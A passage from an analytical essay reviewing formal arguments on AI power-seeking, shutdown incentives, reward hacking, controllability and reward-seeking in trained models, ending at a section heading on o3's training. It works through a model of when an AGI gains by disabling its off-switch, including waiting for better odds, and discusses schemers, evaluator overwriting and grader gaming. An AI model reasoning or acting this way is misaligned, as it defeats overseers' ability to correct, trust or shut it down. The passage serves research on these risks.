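The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

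He argues that Turner and colleagues' results address a different question. Resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop an agent that was already disempowering humanity, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to start. And power in their sense is the ability to get what one wants, which might be to drink green tea or save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. This is a fair criticism of the inference that an agent that keeps its options open will take everything. It is less reassuring when people can switch off an agent that wants to keep running, because the agent then has a reason to act against those people in particular.

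Thorstad's most damaging objection is a thought experiment in which the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If "off" in the example above becomes nine separate end states, there are twelve in total, and going left is best nine times in twelve. The agent now tends to seek shutdown rather than avoid it, merely because the modeller has described being off in more detail.

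A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all nine states alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this, but points out that the argument then depends on how agents value states rather than on how many there are. He seems right that the counts can't be read as probabilities. His alternative, using Dreamland as a safety measure, is much less convincing. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels would earn nothing by counting sheep, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids being off.

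His objection to rearranging rewards is similar. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would prefer to rob her if these values were swapped. If murder and blackmail are also possible, most rearrangements of this person's values favour a crime. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because upbringing and judgement don't assign values at random. Training an AI system doesn't either, though the dispute is about how reliably it produces the values its designers want.

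Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He thinks the designers of the agent in the Bit Universe could easily give the human region a large weight, which would stop the agent from stripping that region to improve others. But the agent would still fill the region with 1s, and people might have wanted some other pattern, so a large weight protects people only if the agent values roughly the right things.

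In the 2026 paper he adds evidence from GPT-4o. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan described to it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do under strong pressure to maximise a score. OpenAI's o3 could presumably also have explained why programmers shouldn't overwrite an evaluator.

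### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney tries to find what is true in the thesis without relying on reinforcement learning. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. It maximises expected utility, where an outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it. He assumes almost nothing about these values. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and the only pattern of values ruled out is indifference between all outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the outcomes.

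If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as a general increase in money or energy might, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. These results are close to obvious, as Tarsney admits, but they apply to survival, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so staying alive rarely removes an option.

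In real choices, an agent usually gains some options and loses others, and Tarsney proves a negative result for such cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

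| Agent's values | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is more likely. Tarsney uses examples like this to show that no ranking of every position by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

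The difficulty disappears when the power is absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, which is at least as good as any other position whatever the agent wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less useful in a crowded world where no agent can hope for that and trying has serious drawbacks. The "sufficiently advanced" agents of the 2022 argument belong to the first group by definition, so his analysis supports the conditional claim about them but gives little reason to expect a takeover attempt from a weaker system.

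The argument has two gaps even for very powerful agents: an agent might dislike seizing power, as most people do, and one agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People would not defer like this to an AI system that wanted something they hated, so some conflict over power seems likely whenever the goals differ enough.

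The argument that survives these criticisms does not depend on counting goals. An agent that receives reward only while it is running loses all later reward if it is shut down, so it has some reason to prevent shutdown. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on what the agent would have to give up to prevent shutdown and how likely it is to succeed.

### Complying or confronting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out this comparison for a simple case. An AGI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. If it complies with its overseers, there is a fixed probability p at each step that they shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor γ, complying is worth

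1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The alternative is to confront the overseers, which means disabling the off-switch or otherwise taking control. Confrontation costs C and uses up the current step, but from the next step on the agent earns 1 forever with no risk of shutdown. It is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C

Since the odds never change, the agent either confronts at once or never does. It confronts if and only if

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

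With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, complying is worth about 50 and secure control is worth 99. The agent would therefore give up as much as 48.75 in reward to gain control, or almost 49 steps' worth. Saklakov also considers a discount factor of 0.9 with a 10% risk of shutdown, in which case the agent would give up at most 3.74.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. It is easy to add the possibility of failure. Suppose that an agent that tries and fails gets shut down immediately, and that it pays the cost either way. Confrontation then pays only if the probability of success is above

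(C + value of complying) / (value of secure control)

For the agent above and a cost of 5, this is 55.25/99, or about 56%. The table shows how the figure changes.

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Cost | Value of complying | Value of secure control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 5 | 50.3 | 99 | 56% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 5 | 91.0 | 999 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 5 | 16.8 | 19 | Never pays |
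| 0.5 | 1% | 5 | 2.0 | 1 | Never pays |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 5 | 91.0 | 99 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 5 | 9.2 | 99 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 40 | 50.3 | 99 | 91% |

The horizon has the largest effect. An agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step can expect to run for about 100 steps, so complying is never worth more than about 100 steps of reward, however patient the agent is. The value of secure control has no such limit, so an agent with a long enough horizon would attempt a takeover even if it was very likely to fail.

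At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent never gains by confronting, whatever the penalty or risk. Control is worth 1, but a compliant agent earns that much in the current step alone. This result depends partly on the assumption that a takeover uses up a step. If the agent kept earning during the takeover, control would be worth 2 and complying about 1.98, so it would confront if the penalty were less than 0.02. A short horizon leaves an agent little or nothing to gain from a takeover, which is the idea behind designs that limit how far ahead an agent looks.

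Overseers who often switch systems off at random give an agent more reason to fight than overseers who rarely do. In the model, the risk of shutdown is the same however the agent behaves, but real overseers could keep it low for a compliant system and switch off one that misbehaves. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the agent in the table would need to be almost certain of success before fighting was worthwhile.

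This protection fails if control gives the agent more than safety from shutdown. Saklakov's agent earns the same reward before and after a takeover, whereas the agent in the 2022 argument could also set its reward as high as the channel allowed. With a discount factor of 0.99, control would be worth 198 if it doubled the reward to 2 per step. Given a 1% risk of shutdown and a cost of 5, the agent would then need only a 28% chance of success to confront its overseers. Even if it believed their promise never to switch it off, it would confront them at any chance above 53%.

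The model also doesn't allow for odds that improve with time, although an agent might learn or gain access to more systems. Suppose the first agent in the table has a 60% chance of success today but will be certain to succeed in ten steps. Confronting now is worth about 54, while complying for ten steps and then confronting is worth about 86, even with the risk of shutdown in the meantime. The agent would wait, and its good behaviour while waiting would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

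### Whether conflict is inevitable

Saklakov draws a broader conclusion than his formula supports. He cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that "almost all" reward functions give a misaligned agent a positive incentive to take over, where "misaligned" means that the agent's reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people. Their theorems establish only that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. His own condition also contradicts the claim, because agents with short horizons or a lot to lose from attempting a takeover do better by complying, whether or not their reward penalises harming people.

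He then lets the overseers choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down first, with each side knowing the other's incentives. If the AGI would lose by confronting them, trust is stable, because neither side gains by attacking. If it would gain, the overseers have a reason to strike first, and the AGI, expecting this, has even more reason to act. Saklakov calls the result "inevitable conflict". But the conflict could end without catastrophe if people switch the AGI off before it acts. His result shows that peaceful coexistence with such an AGI is unstable, not that catastrophe is unavoidable.

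That outcome requires the overseers to know what the agent stands to gain. Saklakov warns that calculating this could be intractable for a large system, because finding the best plan for an agent that sees only part of its world is among the hardest problems that a computer with limited memory can solve. But these results concern exact answers in the worst case, and overseers may only need to know roughly how far ahead a system plans and what it could do to them. Whether the discount factor is 0.5 or 0.999 matters far more than the exact cost.

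## Arguments that the fault can never be removed

A reward maximiser would be less worrying if designers could correct its reward or keep it permanently under control. There are two arguments that they can't. The first is that every grader leaves something unmeasured, so an agent that learns from a grader's scores will always neglect something that matters. The second is that any method of control will eventually fail, and a single failure with a superintelligent system could end human control for good.

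### What the grader doesn't measure

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build the first argument on a result from economics. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift their effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang put an AI agent in the place of the worker. They start from five axioms:

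1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy.
2. The grader measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to what the grader rewards.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.
5. Each extra tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of the pairs of tools, since an agent may use two tools well separately but badly together.

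Each dimension has a weight w for how much it matters to the designers, and the grader gives a weight r to each dimension it measures. A share λ of the agent's motivation comes from the grader, and the rest comes from what the designers want. The agent therefore acts as if a graded dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an ungraded one had the weight (1 − λ)w. Extra effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns.

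The first proposition, which requires only the first four axioms, is that the agent puts less effort into ungraded dimensions than would be ideal, so its work is worth less to the designers. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight for each dimension to the true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every ungraded dimension and higher for every graded one. At the ideal split, moving a little effort between dimensions makes no difference to the designers. But the agent undervalues the ungraded dimensions relative to the graded ones, so it gains by moving effort away from them.

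Suppose an agent writes reports whose clarity and accuracy each have a true weight of 1, but the grader scores only clarity, also with a weight of 1. The agent has 1 unit of effort, and the quality of each trait is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is in proportion to the squares of the agent's weights. If half its motivation comes from the grader and half from the true weights, the agent's weights are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy, so it spends 0.8 of its effort on clarity and 0.2 on accuracy.

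| Motivation from the grader (λ) | Effort on clarity | Effort on accuracy | Value to the designers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 29% |

The proposition covers only values of λ between 0 and 1, so it excludes the pure reward maximiser in the last row. For the agents it covers, some distortion is inevitable, but the loss may be small. Wang and Huang call any such distortion reward hacking, so their term covers both a slightly careless report and OpenAI's circling boat.

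Inevitable distortion doesn't entail catastrophe. Quality in this model can't fall below zero, so an agent that ignores a dimension does no good there but does no harm. An agent that shares even a little of the designers' goal also puts effort into whatever matters most. If accuracy were ungraded but 100 times as important as clarity, an agent with λ = 0.9 would still spend 99% of its effort on accuracy, and the loss would be 0.4%. The model would produce a disaster only if it allowed for harm and the agent cared about almost nothing except its score.

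The claim of inevitability also rests on assumptions that designers might escape. Wang and Huang write that the result holds whatever the alignment method, but they assume that no method brings λ down to 0. They also reject having one grader judge the work as a whole, arguing that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This is mistaken, because if the grader in the example gave one score for clarity plus accuracy, an agent that maximised it would choose the ideal split. A single score is enough if it reflects every quality in the right proportion, though designing one that does may be very hard.

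### More tools and more capable agents

The fifth axiom is about agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. With T tools, the number of quality dimensions is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair does, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who could afford five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions in the first case and 10% in the second. Wang and Huang's second proposition is that the covered share falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. They expect it to grow more slowly. Connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, but checking it against all the existing tools costs more each time.

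If α stays fixed, this is a good reason to expect testing to fall behind. But some tools may never affect each other, such as an agent's calendar and its chemistry software. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and five checks per tool might be enough.

Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that hacking also becomes more severe "without bound". If all the weights are equal, as in the example, the loss depends only on λ and the share of dimensions that the grader covers. At λ = 0.9, the loss is 23% when the grader covers half of the dimensions and 42% when it covers a tenth, but it falls back to 23% at a hundredth and 4% at a thousandth. With no grading at all, the agent would choose the ideal split, because its only remaining motivation would be the designers' own goal. A more realistic model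 might support the conclusion. Wang and Huang propose a test that doesn't depend on the model, which is to give the same AI system more tools and measure whether its ungraded work gets worse.

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent doesn't try to weaken the grader. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would put part of its effort into producing work that the grader can't assess accurately. More capability could then make the outcome worse for the designers. They present this as a formal version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version the agent keeps the same goal, and only its gain from misleading the grader changes. They acknowledge that their analysis is partial. It assumes that agents can deliberately make the grading less accurate, and they haven't shown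 in general that the advantage of doing so keeps rising with capability once it appears.

### When a stand-in for the true goal is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the designers' true goal. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward.

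The paper's example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

That second proxy fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one plan is to clean only the attic, and another is to clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90%. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, then an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is indifferent between all of them. This still holds if the agent is limited to policies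 that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Outside those two cases, some small change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as all the non-random policies in a finite world. The second theorem guarantees that at least one unhackable proxy ranks these policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it can swap places, and a reward that only creates ties is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*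 (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The guarantee has limited practical use because the proxy's ranking might differ from the true reward's by only one tie, and the method for finding the proxy starts from the true reward, which designers usually can't write down.

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every disagreement between the proxy reward and the true reward, including harmless ones. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would get a low proxy reward and a high true one, but no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies, and agents hacked them in five of nine settings.

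They also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that comes much closer to implying catastrophe. If a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter, optimising it can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. This requires that further gains in any one thing are worth less and less while taking more and more away from the others. Unlike Wang and Huang's model, this one puts no limit on the damage. But it still describes an agent that optimises a faulty proxy without restraint. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or using methods that don't optimise a reward, and any of these would be a remedy.

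### Errors in the agent's world model

A correct reward isn't enough if the agent is wrong about the consequences of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to world models. Two world models form an exploitable pair if one implies that policy A will earn more reward than policy B and the other implies the reverse. When the agent can choose among all policies, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless it still ranks every policy correctly or treats them all as equal. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem gives a guarantee for finite lists of policies, but a counterexample shows that no similar guarantee holds for world models.

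The paper then considers only disagreements that exceed a tolerance ε, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error that the agent's world model makes about the probability of any result of a single action. No disagreement larger than ε can occur as long as the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a tolerance of one step's maximum reward, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An agent whose probabilities are wrong by at most 1% can plan safely over 11 steps. Errors of at most 0.01% allow 101 steps, and a horizon of 1,000 steps requires errors no larger than about one in a million. The safe horizon is therefore finite for any imperfect model, but it lengthens as the model improves.

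These errors differ from the fault in the 2022 argument. An agent with a bad world model fails by its own standards as well as its designers', and it might misjudge a takeover as easily as anything else. A better model would make it more reliable at ordinary tasks and more likely to discover how to reach its reward channel.

### Repairing a reward

Designers don't need a perfect proxy if they can find and correct the errors that an agent exploits. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this process. They train an agent on a faulty reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. Somebody states which behaviour is better in each comparison, and a program learns a correction to add to the reward. Where the old reward ranked the two behaviours wrongly, the correction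 tends to lower the reward for the bad one rather than raise it for the good one. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward.

They tested the method in four simulations. In one, the agent set lockdown rules during a pandemic, and its reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so it kept strict rules even when infections were low. In another, it controlled self-driving cars and its reward was average speed, so the cars blocked a slip road to stop other vehicles joining the motorway. The other two involved giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes. Within the limits on the number of comparisons, the repaired rewards led to results at least as good as every rival method's in all four simulations, and better than the reference policy's.

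A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people's judgements. When agents trained on the repaired rewards for longer, the results held up for traffic and the pandemic but eventually got worse for insulin. We would expect this decline if the no-remedy claim were true, since more optimisation gives an agent more chances to find the remaining errors.

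Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable, but only with respect to those two policies. The proof relies on conditions that few real projects would meet. The preferences must be free of errors and reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best possible one, and they must include comparisons between all the courses of events that the two policies could produce.

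Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy meets. They then train the agent to do well under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The true improvement over the reference policy is at least

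rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is the improvement on the proxy and D measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. Both improvements are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.9 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 if D is 2. If D is 10, the formula gives −0.41, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. There is no guarantee if the agent does anything that the reference policy never does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a related idea, in which the agent learns less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

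This work refutes the claim that nobody can do anything about a faulty reward. But its guarantees weaken as an agent's behaviour departs from that of policies people already have. A superhuman agent would be built mainly to do things no existing policy does, so the guarantees are weakest in the case with the highest stakes.

### Whether control can be permanent

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, pointed out that nobody had established that people could control a superintelligence, and argued that full control of advanced AI is impossible. In the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and distinguishes four types of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

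- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control offers both safety and control with complete certainty. He uses a paradox against explicit control. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" can't carry out the order, because obeying it would mean disobeying it. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge, and the other two types trade some safety for some control.

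The paradox shows that no agent, including a human employee, can carry out every order that someone could state. This proves very little about danger, because a machine that responded to a contradictory order by asking for a consistent one would be no threat to anybody.

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. For example, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether running it would harm people. Yampolskiy notes that this result applies to arbitrary programs. Engineers can still verify particular ones, and he accepts that a simple program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Developers could therefore choose to run only programs they can check. It is still an open question whether anyone could build a superintelligence that people can check.

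His argument from time is much stronger. He holds that every security system eventually fails, and that if one hasn't failed yet, people should "just wait longer". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he explains why this matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary computer security. Someone whose account is hacked can get a new password, but humanity would get only one chance. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he compares this to building a perpetual motion machine and puts the chances of success at "close to zero".

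### How risk adds up

With a 1% risk of irrecoverable failure every year, the chance of at least one such failure in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the risk stays at 1%, failure becomes practically certain over a longer period. But if it halves each year (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on), the total risk never exceeds 2%.

| Yearly risk | Failure within 100 years | Failure within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
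| 1% every year | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% every year | 1% | 10% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 5% | 7% |
| 1%, halving each year | 2% | 2% |

In the third row, failure is eventually certain because the yearly risks add up to infinity, but the chance of failure would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. "Every system fails eventually" may therefore describe an urgent danger or one that will never matter, depending on how fast the yearly risk falls.

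Whether the yearly risk would fall is an empirical question that no theorem has settled. Engineers might learn from minor failures, and earlier systems might help to check later ones. But systems that modify themselves could introduce new faults, and each generation could be harder to check than the last. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compares Yampolskiy's with those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures following each breakthrough. If he is right, people can learn from most failures and the yearly risk can fall, whereas on Yampolskiy's view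 the first serious failure may leave nobody able to learn from it.

Permanent certainty is the wrong standard because no policy could meet it. Even a decision not to build superintelligence would fall short, since nobody can guarantee that every later generation will keep to it. Yampolskiy insists that where humanity's existence is at stake there is "no such thing as partial safety". But he accepts that a system which gives up some capability in return for some control could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". His paper quotes a more useful standard from Yudkowsky, who asks for a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" over many rounds of self-modification. This allows some risk in each round, provided the total stays below a limit.

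People would still have to decide on the limit, and many would refuse a 2% chance of extinction. They would also need a way to estimate the risk without counting irrecoverable failures, since they would need the estimate before the first one. Yampolskiy is right that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build the system. But their failure to show that the total risk is small would be a reason not to run the system, not proof that no safe version could exist.

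## The o3 training run and whether trained models seek reward

The conditional claim applies to trained models only if training makes them pursue reward. People mostly argued about whether it does until researchers began to measure it, most directly in unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3.

### The dispute over what reward does

Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. He imagined a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and those are about rubbish, bins and how to move an arm. The agent may later work out what the button does. But training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the button, and the agent has a reason not to press it, since doing so would train the agent to press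 buttons instead of tidying up. Similarly, people sometimes avoid a drug because they expect to like it too much.

Turner disputed the common argument that training must end with agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. He replied that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people care about other things. Selection for reward also favours anything that reliably comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. Turner accepted that AIXI would pursue reward, but he didn't think real training leads to anything like it.

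In his essay on the six assumptions, Cohen replied that an agent can't do well at a series of unfamiliar video games without deliberately trying to get reward. He expects an agent that has learned to do this in games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. He also rejected the comparison with people, because they are born with many of their drives and don't learn everything from reward.

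One reader objected that an agent might pursue a high score for some further reason, such as liking games or being competitive. Cohen thought the reason made no difference, just as anyone could predict that a wanted man would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, whatever his motive. The reason makes no difference while the agent keeps pursuing the score, but it determines when the agent stops. An agent that values its score only as evidence of what people want has no reason to write the score itself, because that score would not be evidence. Success in unfamiliar settings requires an agent to learn from reward, but Cohen's argument needs the stronger claim that the agent would still pursue reward once it could get it without doing the task.

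Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned about reward. But a language model's first stage of training includes text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't, by itself, produce a system that reliably chooses reward over the finished task when it can have only one. He thinks almost all the cheating that developers have seen consists of unintended ways to complete a task, as with OpenAI's boat. It is harder to describe o3's overwriting of the evaluator that way.

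He also points out that a model's written reasoning can't settle the matter. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may mean it literally, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AI systems talk in its training text, or pursuing reward for the sake of something else.

### Why training leaves the motive open

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why several motives can fit the same training equally well. They define a motive as a part of the model's computation that favours actions expected to lead to some result. Reinforcement learning strengthens a motive when the actions it favours earn reward. To predict which motives will last, they draw a causal diagram in which the model's actions affect the tests it passes and the scores it gets, these determine its reward, and reward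 determines how much influence the motive has in the deployed model. Training can strengthen a motive to seek reward, something that produces reward, or something that the model can achieve only by surviving training.

If a programming task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward is the number of tests passed, correct code passes only nine.

| What the model is after | Why it passes the wrong test | Reward | If developers openly offer high reward for harmful behaviour |
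|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | It doesn't | 9 | It declines |
| Reward | The test adds to its score | 10 | It accepts, even if they will retrain it as a result |
| A long-term goal that needs influence after release | A high score helps it survive training | 10 | It declines, to avoid giving itself away |
| A mixture of habits, including one of special-casing failed tests | The habit applies | 10 | It depends on the habits |

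Mallen and Shlegeris call the model with a long-term goal a schemer and the mixture of habits a kludge. The training algorithm can't distinguish between the three models that score 10, and it favours all of them over the honest model, which does what the developers intended. If the faulty test were corrected, the honest model would also score 10.

Reward therefore doesn't determine which motive a model ends up with, and the other considerations favour different motives. A general motive like reward-seeking works in every training task, including new ones for which the model has no habit. Schemers may be likely because many different long-term goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training. Habits are quicker to act on than reasoning about reward or the distant future, and a handful may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader. Training also ends well before models reach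 the best possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish it without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from text.

Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. A model that openly takes the offer in the last column of the table would probably fail, so this testing selects against simple reward-seekers. It is meant to favour the honest model, but a schemer that recognises the test also passes. Mallen and Shlegeris add that their approach will predict little if a model's motives depend heavily on the order in which it learned things. For example, a model that was caught and penalised for cheating early on may never try a subtler cheat that would have worked.

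If this analysis is right, reinforcement learning can produce a reward maximiser, but doesn't inevitably do so. Good behaviour in training won't show whether it has, because all of these models behave well when the grader rewards what the developers want. To find out, an experiment has to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published such an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

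Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the obvious way to change a model's beliefs, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users over the grader because it thought the real graders would reward that. A reward-seeker can therefore pass the test by seeking reward, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

Højmark and colleagues instead gave the model the beliefs through further training. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where the grader has a certain preference. They then trained the model on these documents the same way models first learn from text. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

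Their first attempts failed because beliefs spread from one authority to another. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain programming style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. They therefore gave the grader an opponent. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy read about 4,600 documents on each side, with the amounts of text matched. The measurement is

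gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is the share of answers in which the model uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Since a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move, they usually compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), rather than the rates themselves.

They used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the style favoured by the grader against one favoured by users, favoured by OpenAI's leadership, or required by an invented European law on code clarity. The law was a control, which they expected the model to care about least.

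To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. Across four sets of tasks, it failed only on the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of them. The researchers blame the training of that version, noting that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour is hard to interpret. A change in the gap between versions of a model is better evidence.

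### What happened as o3's training went on

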